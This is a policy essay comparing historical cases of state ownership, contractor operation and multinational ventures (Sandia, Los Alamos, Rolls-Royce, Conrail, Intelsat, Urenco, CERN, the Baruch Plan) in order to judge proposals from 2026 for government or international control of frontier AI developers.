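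AT&T set up a subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, to employ the staff outside the civil service, and lent it a few managers and specialists. These numbered 14 among 1,742 employees in November 1949, and 13 among about 8,200 in 1987. The government reimbursed every expense except those caused by the willful misconduct or bad faith of the top officers. It also accepted liability for accidents, even when the contractor had been negligent. Until 1983 AT&T could sell Sandia only communications equipment, so it had little chance to direct Sandia's purchases to itself.

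The contract ran for a fixed term, so either side could leave when it ended. AT&T decided in 1992 to leave when its term ended the following year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T to Quit as Manager of Weapons Lab*. Martin Marietta, a defense company, took over, and the laboratory kept operating with its staff.

AT&T had something to gain in 1949. The Justice Department had just sued to separate it from its factories, and Wilson left his talks with the impression that officials would not press the case. They did, but a 1956 settlement let AT&T keep the factories. Furman, whose history Sandia published, gives more weight to the company's tradition of public service as a motive. Whatever its motive, a company that runs a vital laboratory as a favor can expect some goodwill from the government that regulates it.

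#### The cost in accountability

Contractor operation made it hard to say who was responsible when something went wrong. *History's Coils* (Pelfrey, 2018) reports that the FBI suspected Wen Ho Lee, a scientist in the weapons design division at Los Alamos, of spying for China. The FBI told the laboratory's director but forbade him to tell the president of the university that operated the laboratory, although the university was responsible for following the security rules. The president learned of the case about a day before the press reported it in March 1999. Lee eventually pleaded guilty to one count of downloading classified information, and the judge criticized the government's conduct.

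In 2002 there were reports of fraud in purchasing at the Los Alamos laboratory. Auditors examined 170,000 transactions and found $3,000 of fraud and $320,000 of questionable costs, in a purchasing budget of $120 million. It was more worrying that the laboratory had fired two employees who reported problems and had not acted on more than 250 audit recommendations. The energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, blamed the university that ran it for "systemic management failures" and opened the contract to competing bids (*LANL Contract to Open for Bid*, Physics Today, 2003).

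#### What a larger fee bought

The Energy Department raised the maximum yearly fee for running Los Alamos from $8.7 million to $79 million to attract industrial managers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Next Los Alamos Lab Manager to Get Hefty Pay Hike* (2005). The University of California joined the engineering company Bechtel and two other firms to win the contract, and a similar group took over Livermore.

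The National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) reviewed the results of the change. The fee at Los Alamos was about $60 million a year. With new taxes and pension payments, the change cost each laboratory roughly $100 million a year, about 6 percent of what Los Alamos received from the department for science and engineering in 2010. Staff abruptly stopped being university employees, and many thought the new terms were worse. But only about 4 percent left Los Alamos each year, and the reviewers found no evidence that managers had distorted the science to earn their fee.

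Scientists complained that they needed approval to work at home, take a computer off the site or buy office supplies. The reviewers heard similar complaints at Sandia, whose contractor and fee had hardly changed since 1993, and concluded that declining trust, rather than the new contracts, had led officials to supervise in more detail and scientists to avoid risk. A later review that year also found "a culture of audit and risk avoidance", according to Nextgov's *Report Flags Weapons Lab Oversight* (2013).

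The department later moved away from the idea that large fees would improve the laboratories. Bruce Held, then acting head of its weapons agency, said that profit did not motivate laboratory staff (ExchangeMonitor, 2014). In 2018 the department awarded the contract to run Los Alamos to the University of California, Texas A&M University and the nonprofit Battelle (Physics Today, *UC hangs on to the Los Alamos contract*). The National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) found that relations between the agency and its contractors had improved since 2014, though staff still complained about paperwork.

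### Rolls-Royce

Rolls-Royce is the closest past case to a frontier developer. It had to keep improving a difficult technology while competing with two strong American rivals, General Electric and Pratt & Whitney. In 1968 it agreed to supply RB211 engines for Lockheed's new airliner at a low fixed price. Its carbon-fiber fan blades then failed a bird-strike test, and the engine's estimated launch cost rose from £65.5 million to £135 million by late 1970. The company became insolvent and entered receivership in February 1971.

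The Conservative government had promised to stop rescuing failing companies, but Rolls-Royce engines powered much of Britain's air force. The government therefore bought the engine business from the receiver, without the cars, at a fair price to be negotiated between the two sides (Hansard, 1971). *Corporate Governance, Innovation, and Competitive Performance in the Commercial Turbofan Industry* (Lazonick and Prencipe, 2002) follows the company from the 1960s to 2001 and examines how it kept developing one type of engine under different owners.

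The new state-owned company did its own hiring, and its staff did not become civil servants. It brought back retired engineers, two of them over 70, to fix the RB211 engine. Experienced staff had few other places to work, because Rolls-Royce had bought its last large British competitor in 1966. Airlines, however, could buy American engines. Lockheed agreed to pay more for the RB211, which removed one cause of the bankruptcy.

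Rolls-Royce needed the government's permission for any investment above £25 million. Otherwise it set its own commercial policy, according to *Rolls-Royce Engines* (1978), an article in an aviation journal. Ministers and managers still quarreled. The chairman, Sir Kenneth Keith, told the Labour minister Tony Benn that he had taken the job on condition that junior ministers and civil servants did not interfere. Benn replied that a nationalized company "must be accountable for what it does". Keith later fought with the state holding company that Labour had put in charge of Rolls-Royce, until the next government moved Rolls-Royce to a ministry in 1979.

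The government kept funding the company through these quarrels. Hansard (1986) lists £508 million in share capital between 1971 and 1982, and £604 million toward engine programs by March 1985. The company repaid its government loans, except for £10 million that was converted into shares, and the government had received about £119 million from engine sales. In 1987 the government sold the company for £1.36 billion, more than the roughly £1 billion net it had put in, but prices had about tripled since 1975.

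#### How much ownership contributed

State ownership probably explains why the engine survived. In 1971 one minister told Parliament that Britain could stay in the industry without the engine, and private lenders had already declined to carry its full cost. The private company's engineers had designed it in the 1960s with three shafts, one inside another, which made it shorter and stiffer than its rivals and easier to enlarge.

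Ownership explains Rolls-Royce's return to profit less well. The company lost £58 million in 1979 and £193 million in 1983, when a strong pound and then an airline recession hurt its sales. It cut its workforce from 62,000 to 41,000 between 1980 and 1984, and returned to profit when the market recovered. All this happened before the government sold the company, although the prospect of a sale may have encouraged the cuts.

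The company also made and corrected its largest strategic mistake while the state owned it. In 1984 it agreed to take a minority share in General Electric's largest engine, which in effect meant it would stop making the largest engines itself. Its engineers then found that they could make the RB211 more powerful without widening its fan, and the partnership ended in 1986. By one account, its share of the world civil engine market rose from 5 percent at the sale to 20 percent in 1990.

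Lazonick and Prencipe credit the career engineers who kept control of strategy under every owner. Their explanation is convincing for the technology, but the same engineers had led the private company into bankruptcy. The government appointed new directors in 1971, and the engineers did their best work after others took over the finances.

### Conrail

Seven railroads in the American Northeast and Midwest were bankrupt by 1973. Congress combined most of what remained of them into Conrail, a for-profit company that began running in April 1976 with over 99,000 employees. The government paid for new track and covered losses, and in return it acquired nearly all of the company. These figures come from *Economic Viability of Conrail* (Dayton 1986), a study for the Congressional Budget Office.

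| Year | Net income, $ million | Federal purchases of Conrail securities, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | −412 | 668 |
| 1978 | −430 | 774 |
| 1979 | −221 | 729 |
| 1980 | −244 | 490 |
| 1981 | 39 | 135 |
| 1982 | 174 | 0 |
| 1983 | 313 | 0 |
| 1984 | 500 | 0 |
| 1985 | 442 | 0 |

Congress authorized $2.1 billion to make Conrail profitable by the end of 1979. The company soon said it would need another $1.3 billion, according to GAO's *Conrail Faces Continuing Problems* (1978), a report by Congress's auditors. By 1980 Conrail had finished most of the rebuilding and was still losing money.

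The Staggers Act of 1980 then gave all railroads more freedom to set prices and drop unprofitable routes. A 1981 law that applied only to Conrail moved its loss-making commuter trains to local authorities, ended lifetime job protection, required wage concessions and exempted the company from state taxes. Under the same law, the Transportation Department would begin selling Conrail in pieces if it failed a profitability test in 1983. Managers and unions now had good reason to doubt that the Treasury would go on covering losses.

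The government owned Conrail before and after it became profitable in 1981, so a change of owner cannot explain the improvement. GAO's *Railroad Regulation* (1990) found that the Staggers Act had made the whole industry more competitive, so Conrail would probably have gained from it under any owner. The 1981 law gave Conrail help that other railroads did not get. In the U.S. Code's *Conrail Privatization*, Congress later credited that law with making the company self-sustaining, though Congress had reason to praise its own law. Dayton credits both laws without dividing the gain between them. Federal money had rebuilt the track, and without usable track Conrail could have done little with its new freedom.

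The Transportation Department doubted that Conrail could survive alone, so it wanted to sell the company to Norfolk Southern, a larger railroad. Dayton's forecast, however, showed Conrail covering its costs for ten years even with a severe recession. The Norfolk Southern plan fell through, and in March 1987 the government sold its 85 percent of the shares to the public for $1.65 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Eager Investors Buy Conrail Stock, Drive Up Price* (1987). Taxpayers had put in $7.4 billion, including $2.8 billion for the estates of the bankrupt railroads, and in return they mainly got continued freight service.

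### The government department

Britain's Post Office ran the telephones as a government department until 1969, when it became a public corporation. Until then, its staff were civil servants on civil-service pay. It had a legal monopoly almost everywhere, and the government had no plan to sell it.

The department had good engineers. During the Second World War, Tommy Flowers and his colleagues at its research station built Colossus, an early electronic computer that helped break German codes. Yet customers waited for ordinary telephones because new lines required spending that the Treasury had to approve.

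France's telephone service was also part of a ministry, and it expanded quickly once it could raise private money. The financial rules therefore seem to have mattered more than the staff's legal status.

### The forms side by side

| Form | Example | Staff | Investment | Safety | Political capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private company with a licensing regulator | US power reactors | No change of employer | Private money, with delays for approval | Strong if the regulator can stop work | Officials may favor or punish license holders |
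| Compelled orders | Masks and ventilators during Covid-19 | Little direct effect | The government pays for what it orders | Little direct effect | Officials can use the threat as pressure |
| Minority stake | Intel | Little direct effect | One-time support | Officials may go easy on rules that reduce the share price | Officials may favor the company over rivals |
| Golden share | U.S. Steel | Can keep plants open | Remains private | Little direct effect | Depends on how narrow the veto is |
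| Temporary control with guaranteed income | US railroads and telephones from 1917 | Managers mostly stayed | The Treasury covered losses | Little evidence | High, by industry as well as politicians |
| State-owned enterprise | Saudi Aramco, Venezuela's PDVSA | Stayed at Aramco, purged at PDVSA | Good if the company keeps enough of its income | Better with a separate regulator, as Norway had for Statoil | High if ministers control the board |
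| Contractor-operated | Los Alamos, Sandia | Stayed through changes of operator | Public money, with close supervision | Poor at weapons plants without an outside regulator | Less patronage, but contractors gain influence |
| Rescue followed by sale | Rolls-Royce, Conrail | Many jobs lost, but core skills survived | Public money first, then customers' | Little evidence | Clashes with ministers, limited by a sale |
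| Government department | British state telephones | Secure jobs, rigid pay | Slow, with France as an exception | Depends on self-policing, which worked for US Navy reactors | Ministers control prices and budgets |
| Expropriation | Iran in 1951 | Foreign experts left | Buyers and suppliers withdrew | Little evidence | High |

Enterprises kept their skills best when the state left an existing organization in place and worst when it took over against the will of the people who ran it. Among those left in place, commercial companies with their own customers usually did better than government departments. But the form is a weak guide by itself, because Aramco and PDVSA had the same form and different results.

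Several conditions recur in the successes. Experienced people kept running the technical work, as at Aramco and Rolls-Royce. Funding either covered several years at a time or came from customers. People outside the enterprise could also judge the results, because airlines chose between engines, Canada's state railway had a private competitor, and the bomb laboratories had nuclear tests. Conrail improved once it no longer had to pay for a public service out of its own income.

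A credible exit also helped. Conrail had a deadline, while Sandia's contract would expire and could then go to another operator. But such contracts can become permanent in practice. As of about 2020, the Energy Department's agreement with Stanford University for a physics laboratory dated from 1962 and had never been opened to competition. At privatized oil companies, results mostly improved before the sale, which suggests that preparing for an exit can help as much as the exit itself.

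### Which forms could fit a frontier developer

#### Secrecy

The contractor-operated laboratory suits secret work best. At Sandia, the government controlled security and could demand any record, and the government could hold an AI developer's model weights on similar terms. Such laboratories can still have security lapses. In 2000, two computer drives containing nuclear weapons data disappeared at Los Alamos and were later found behind a copying machine.

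After the Lee case, the department extended lie-detector tests to thousands of employees and restricted foreign visitors. Pelfrey reports that the university's president feared these rules would hurt morale and the quality of the science. The same rules would be harder on an AI developer because it employs many foreign researchers.

#### Pay

The National Academies found that contractors can hire specialists who might not take federal jobs. Technology companies had already made recruiting harder by the time of the National Research Council's review. A Livermore manager who hired mainly computing specialists said that about 80 percent of candidates accepted his offers, down from 98 percent.

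Federal law also limits how much of one person's pay the government will reimburse under many contracts. The limit started at $487,000 a year in 2014 and has since passed $600,000, though agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers. If a researcher earned $5 million and the government reimbursed $650,000, the contractor would have to pay the other $4.35 million. The whole $60 million fee at Los Alamos would cover that difference for about 14 such researchers. An AI laboratory would need exceptions for most of its senior staff, and Congress would have to defend them to voters.

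A state-owned company could set its own pay more easily. Rolls-Royce is a weak guide to whether that would be enough to keep AI researchers, because its engineers would have had to emigrate to design large engines for another company, while an AI researcher can often change employers without moving.

#### Customers

Los Alamos works mainly for the government and does not depend on sales to the public. A frontier developer earns money from millions of users and learns from them which features work. If it became a laboratory like Los Alamos, the government would have to replace that income or set up a separate company to sell the models.

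A company can keep its customers under state ownership. Airlines and air forces around the world went on buying Rolls-Royce engines while the British state owned the company. But AI developers' customers often send them private documents, which Rolls-Royce's customers did not have to do, so foreign companies might be less willing to trust a model that the American government owned.

#### Combining the forms

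A government could leave the developer commercial and put the classified models in a separate government-owned laboratory. The developer could lend the laboratory a few experienced people, much as AT&T did at Sandia. The contract would need to ban the use of the laboratory's secrets in commercial products, or the developer's rivals would have good reason to object. The government would gain a secure place for military work but no control over the models the public uses, which would still need a regulator.

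Rescue followed by sale makes sense only if a developer fails and no private buyer will keep it running. The government could buy the business from a receiver and keep its researchers and customers, under a law that sets a Conrail-style deadline. Rolls-Royce had 16 years to recover because its engine design stayed useful for decades. Conrail got about two years after the 1981 law, which is still enough time for several generations of AI models. A rescued developer would have to start training its next model almost at once, so the rescue law would need to fund it.

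## Putting a developer under several governments

In every case described so far, a single government owned, ran or regulated the enterprise. If several governments shared an AI developer, they could split the cost, and political capture would be harder because each partner would have a reason to watch the others. But the partners would have to agree on decisions that a private rival could make quickly on its own.

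Three shared enterprises have lasted for decades. Intelsat built a worldwide satellite network, Urenco enriches uranium for power stations, and CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body ownership of the most dangerous nuclear work, but it never took effect.

| Case | Who held the technology | Who could block a decision | Did it stay at the technical front? |
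|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, from 1964 | Mostly American companies, which built satellites that the members owned jointly | The United States alone, or the Europeans together on important matters | Yes, until fiber-optic cables took its telephone traffic |
| Urenco, from 1970 | Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany | Any of the three governments, on secrets and exports | Yes, and it still does |
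| CERN, from 1954 | The laboratory, which publishes its results | No country alone, on most questions | Yes, and it still does |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The United States, until a new authority took over | Nobody, on punishing a violation | It never started |

### Intelsat

In 1961 the US government committed itself to a global system of communications satellites, mainly to win a round of the space race and gain influence in developing countries. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the country had the technology and money to build the system alone. It chose to share because a network imposed by Washington would have been poor propaganda, and because other countries had to allow ground stations on their soil. Without the government's commitment, AT&T would probably have built a private network for rich countries, where most telephone traffic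 was.

In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with three of its 15 directors appointed by the U.S. president. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat. Members invested money and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. Comsat managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

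Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the network. The United States started with about 60 percent, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. After 60 days of deadlock over budgets, contracts or launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not stop them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

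The first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Soviet Union did not launch its rival, Intersputnik, until 1971, and it stayed small.

The Europeans soon complained about American dominance. Comsat represented the largest member and also managed the system for all the members. American companies won most of the contracts because Intelsat shared out work in proportion to investment only when a member's bid was competitive. France and West Germany built their own satellites, called Symphonie, but the United States would launch them only if they were not used commercially. That condition strengthened the French argument for a European rocket, which became Ariane.

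Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 after four years of talks. They capped the American vote at 40 percent, made regional networks easier to set up and removed Comsat as manager by 1979. American negotiators had expected to lose influence over time. They wanted control in the early years, when members chose what type of satellite to build, and they got the type that best served poor countries and the US military.

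This bargain depended on both sides expecting the American lead to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that if AI lets the leading country pull further ahead, the United States would have less reason to promise its partners more power later.

Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, then faced competition from domestic networks, then regional networks, then fiber-optic cables. Its rules barred it from charging poor countries more than rich ones, so when competition forced it to cut prices on busy routes, it had to cut them everywhere. Rich members were then paying for a service that others could provide, and the end of the Cold War removed the American political motive for supporting it. Intelsat was privatized in 2001.

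### Urenco

Most reactors need uranium that contains more of one isotope than natural uranium does. Enrichment plants can raise that isotope's share by spinning uranium gas at very high speed in centrifuges, and the same machines can make material for bombs. In the 1960s Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were each developing centrifuges. They signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970, agreeing to combine their work.

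The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and German energy companies own the rest. Managers run the business, but a committee of the British, Dutch and German governments, which must decide unanimously, controls secrecy and the transfer of technology to other countries. Any of the three governments can therefore stop a dangerous export, but none can use that veto to set prices or choose suppliers.

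Each of the three partners could develop centrifuges alone, but collaborating gave them a larger market and let them share the costs. West Germany, which had given up the right to make nuclear weapons, also got an enrichment industry that its neighbors could watch.

Urenco's centrifuge technology did very well. A centrifuge plant uses roughly a fiftieth as much electricity as the gaseous diffusion plants that the United States and France relied on for decades. France later replaced its diffusion plant with centrifuges from a joint venture with Urenco, and Urenco owns the main commercial enrichment plant in the United States.

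It did much worse at keeping secrets. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam company that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent over two weeks at the Almelo plant translating German centrifuge designs into Dutch. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with design information and knowledge of the companies that supplied the parts. Pakistan used the technology to make nuclear weapons, and Khan's network later sold it to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

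Sharing made the theft easier, because the German designs were in the Netherlands only because of the partnership. Khan also got access through a subcontractor that none of the three governments watched closely enough. National projects leak too, but every partner adds employees, suppliers and offices that a spy can target.

An AI developer would have more to lose from a similar theft. Pakistan needed most of a decade to turn Khan's knowledge into a working enrichment plant, whereas a thief could use stolen model weights almost at once.

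### CERN

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 because particle accelerators were becoming too expensive for any one of them. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority and the budget needs two-thirds, so no country has a veto over ordinary business. The founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public.

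CERN has been a leading center for particle physics for decades. In 1993 the US Congress canceled a larger American accelerator after spending about $2 billion, because its estimated cost kept rising. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider the next year, and physicists used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012. CERN's members fund projects over many years, which helped it avoid the annual budget fights that hurt the American project.

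CERN could easily be open about its research because its findings, such as the Higgs boson, can't be sold or used as weapons. It also had little competition for staff, since no private company builds large colliders. A frontier AI developer's work could be sold or used as a weapon, and the developer would have to compete with private companies for staff.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous step, from mining uranium to making bomb material. Countries could do safer work under license. The plan drew on a State Department report that recommended spreading the plants that made bomb material among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would still have their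 own.

Baruch added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union proposed banning and destroying the weapons before setting up any system of inspection.

The order mattered because the Soviet Union had its own program. It would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop work on a bomb while the Americans kept their bombs and the knowledge of how to make more. Its first reactor started up on 25 December 1946. Six days later the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

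Some historians doubt that either government expected the other to accept. Even if both were sincere, the plan offered the Soviet Union little it could not get on its own within a few years.

### How well the patterns hold

People who study these cases for lessons about AI tend to conclude that members join for a benefit they cannot get alone, that one partner leads, and that a rival already running its own program stays out.

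The pattern on benefits holds best, though the benefit need not be technical. The United States could have built Intelsat's network alone, but it could not have won the same goodwill. The Baruch Plan did not offer the Soviet Union such a benefit, and Intelsat eventually stopped offering one to its richest members.

Leadership varies much more across these projects. The United States led Intelsat because it had nearly all the technology. Urenco's three founders each had their own centrifuges, and CERN's founders were working together to catch up with the United States, so neither organization needed a leader. A shared AI developer would start out closer to Intelsat if it included the United States and closer to CERN if it didn't.

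Rivals stayed out of shared projects while the rivalry was intense, but some joined later. The Soviet Union joined Intelsat in 1991, 20 years after setting up its own network. Russia had decades of experience with its own space stations when the United States invited it into the International Space Station in 1993. Members of ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France, include the United States, Russia and China, which all had fusion programs before they joined. In these cases, either the rivalry had eased or the technology was too far from practical use to give anyone an early advantage, and neither is true of AI in 2026.

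### A partnership led by the United States

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading AI companies. It would grow in five phases:

1. The partners agree on a pilot project and commit to buying the next generation of AI chips in advance, because other customers will already have ordered the current one.
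2. They build a computing cluster, probably in the United States, and train a frontier model under strict safety testing. Members get access to the model online or through licensed organizations.
3. If the pilot works, they build a larger cluster every year or two. CERN grew in a similar way, with a separate decision on each new accelerator.
4. Private and national projects join the partnership, which gets first claim on the most advanced chips and might eventually be the only buyer.
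5. The partnership reaches agreements with rival countries, which could inspect some of its work but could not join, because of the risk of espionage.

Belfield ranks this plan against private companies and a purely national project on seven qualities. He puts it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his judgments, and the historical cases offer little evidence on safety, the most important quality.

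The allies have more bargaining power over AI than the Europeans had over satellites, because they could refuse to supply a purely American project. ASML in the Netherlands makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips.

But Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after consulting its partners, because formal votes could cause gridlock or leave the US outvoted. The allies' main protection would be the right to leave. Britain's experience in the Manhattan Project suggests that this right can offer little protection. Britain sent research and scientists to the American bomb program, and under a 1943 agreement neither country could use the bomb without the other's consent. In 1946 Congress barred the sharing of nuclear secrets. Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948 and had to build its own bomb. By then it had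 already shared what it knew, so threatening to leave would have given it no leverage.

The fourth phase would also remove most of the competition that helps customers and auditors detect political abuse of a model. Belfield accepts that going from perhaps four frontier projects to one would concentrate power, but argues that rising costs are concentrating it anyway.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would give the allies votes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The plan, which includes a draft treaty, is a work in progress, and its author calls the specifics "almost certainly off-base".

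The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing companies to develop the AI and would ban large training runs outside the project unless the project approved them. The United States would own 52 percent, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that followed the rules, and other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent.

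The United States could win ordinary votes alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The founder requirement makes this a stronger check than Intelsat had.

However, the draft treaty leaves out the condition about founders, and without it the check could disappear. Companies could buy shares but would not get votes. Suppose companies bought the whole 23 percent and the project counted only shares with votes. The American share would then be

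52 ÷ (100 − 23) ≈ 67.5 percent

which is just over two-thirds. The United States could make every major decision alone, even though it owned barely half of the project.

The plan does give the other founders some physical control. Half the computing would be outside the United States, every founder could shut down the data centers, and, if the technology allows it, each would hold part of the encrypted model weights. This resembles the 1946 idea of spreading nuclear plants among countries. Such control would be more useful than a right to leave, as long as no partner could secretly copy the complete weights while the model was running.

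China could join, but not as a founder. Taiwan would not be a founder either, because leaving it out might make China more likely to join. China would have to stop its largest training runs, and in return it would get a small share of the 10 percent set aside for countries that follow the rules. The plan divides half of that 10 percent equally among countries and half by population. China has about 17 percent of the world's people, so it would receive roughly 0.9 percent of the project, plus whatever it could buy.

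China's models are only months behind the American ones, so the plan is close to the offer the Soviet Union turned down in 1946. China would give up a working program first and then rely on a rival's promises. The plan also offers access to models and a promise not to use AI against other countries' sovereignty, and it would exclude countries that refused from AI-related trade. Those terms might matter more to China if it expected to lose the race badly.

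Forethought suggests that such a project could start quickly, since Intelsat took only two years to get from the American law to the interim agreements. Two years is quick for a treaty but slow compared with the pace of AI development. The United States had also committed to sharing in principle before it negotiated, and American AI companies have made no comparable commitment.

### Europe's shared laboratory

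Seven European governments and the European Commission launched a joint AI laboratory on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) names Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland as the founding countries of the European Future AI Initiative. The laboratory will be a nonprofit based on open science, with more than €1 billion to start. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have promised €800 million of that over five years. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027 and aims to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers.

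The motive matches CERN's. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can preserve some independence. The laboratory will pursue research that its founders consider too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for universities.

Its resources are small for frontier work. The governments plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year, which is

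100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips

running day and night. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that is worth $300 million a year, about 4 percent of what OpenAI spent on computing in 2024. The laboratory could still make an important discovery, since it plans to look beyond today's language models, but it could not train the largest models in competition with American companies.

The think tank CFG's *frontier ai initiative*, which analyzes a similar European proposal, argues that a public-private nonprofit is under less pressure to "release or perish" and can take more research risks. It also supports handing successful projects to private investors later. This would be a sensible way to pay for growth, but companies that took over the work would have good reason to stop publishing it. Open science would also be harder to defend if the laboratory discovered something dangerous, a problem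 CERN's particle physicists have not faced.

The European Union's planned "gigafactories" are a separate project. They would give scientists and companies computing power to build their own models, so governments would share the machines without taking joint control of a developer. DW reports that public money will cover €10 billion of their cost and private investors €20 billion. In European Interest's *EU’ InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI*, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen calls the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI", but CERN runs shared experiments and publishes the results.

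### The call for common rules

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on 23 November 2026 for a global framework within a year to manage the risks of AI, with independent oversight. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. The proposal concerns rules for developers and would not require any government to give up or share ownership of a developer.

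*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a similar appeal in September from the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission. They wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body.

Nuclear history gives some reason to think countries can agree on rules more easily than on shared ownership. In 1957, eleven years after the Baruch Plan, countries including the United States and the Soviet Union founded the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency promotes and inspects peaceful nuclear technology, while countries keep their own reactors. It had limited powers at first, and the countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them. An AI agency on the same model might do little to restrain American and Chinese developers, the ones it would most need to inspect.

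Participants at the Barbados meeting where Guterres made his first call also made a more modest proposal for sharing. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that they wanted governments, businesses and charities to set up regional pools of chips so that every country would have a basic level of computing power.

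## Three AI proposals judged by the record

The American proposals of 2026 would bring AI developers under one government rather than several. Three have terms definite enough to compare with past takeovers. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would put half the stock of large AI companies into a public fund. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. Researchers and a congressional advisory body have described a single government-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

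| | Sanders's fund | 5 percent stake | Single project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Half the public fund, half private shareholders | 95 percent private | Private companies under compelled contracts, or the government |
| Operator | The companies' managers | The company's managers | Project leaders chosen by the government |
| Who decides on release and use | Boards on which the fund has many or all of the seats | The company, under the government pressure that already exists | A government board or the president |
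| Position in early December 2026 | In a Senate committee since June | Proposal reported in July, no deal announced | No law or program |

The predictions assume that each proposal takes effect as published. The percentages are judgments of how strongly the record supports each prediction, and another reader could reasonably set many of them ten points higher or lower.

### Half the stock in a public fund

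The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI. It counts data centers, the chips inside them, advanced robots and models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as AI, so Nvidia would owe the tax along with frontier developers such as OpenAI.

American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones to the Treasury, giving the government half the company's shares. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each would be worth about half as much.

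The companies' managers would still run daily operations. A seven-member commission inside the Treasury Department would vote the fund's shares and pick its directors, who could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit without risking a shareholder lawsuit. Sanders initially wanted "equal representation on each company's board", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders proposes having government take half of Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The bill goes further by requiring the commission to take as many seats as its shares allow. At an ordinary company, a shareholder with half the votes can usually win every seat because some other shareholders don't vote.

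Anthropic would apparently also have to issue a matching share of each special class, including the one that appoints most of its board. Two equal holders of that class could then deadlock.

Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI work, while AT&T had about two years to prepare for its breakup in 1984. No owner of the new AI company could be in any other business. Read literally, this rule would force Amazon and Google to sell their shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft to sell its shares in OpenAI.

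BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists Sanders as the only sponsor and records no action after 18 June, when the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in early January. Sanders could reintroduce it under the new Democratic majorities, but it would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

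The proposed ownership closely resembles Aramco's in the 1970s, when the state was a part owner and the American companies still ran the oil fields. But Saudi Arabia paid for its shares, so taking half a company without payment is closer to Mexico's expropriation in 1938.

#### Staff

A researcher with $10 million in unvested stock would have about $5 million the day after the tax. Making up the difference would be expensive for the company because the tax also applies to later stock awards. For every share it gave an employee, it would have to give the fund another. Awards made before the law would also be taxed if they vested afterward.

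At least twice as many senior researchers would therefore probably leave OpenAI and Anthropic in the first year as in the year before (55 percent likely). Most would go to start-ups below the $200 million threshold or to laboratories abroad, such as AMI Labs, AI researcher Yann LeCun's company in Paris.

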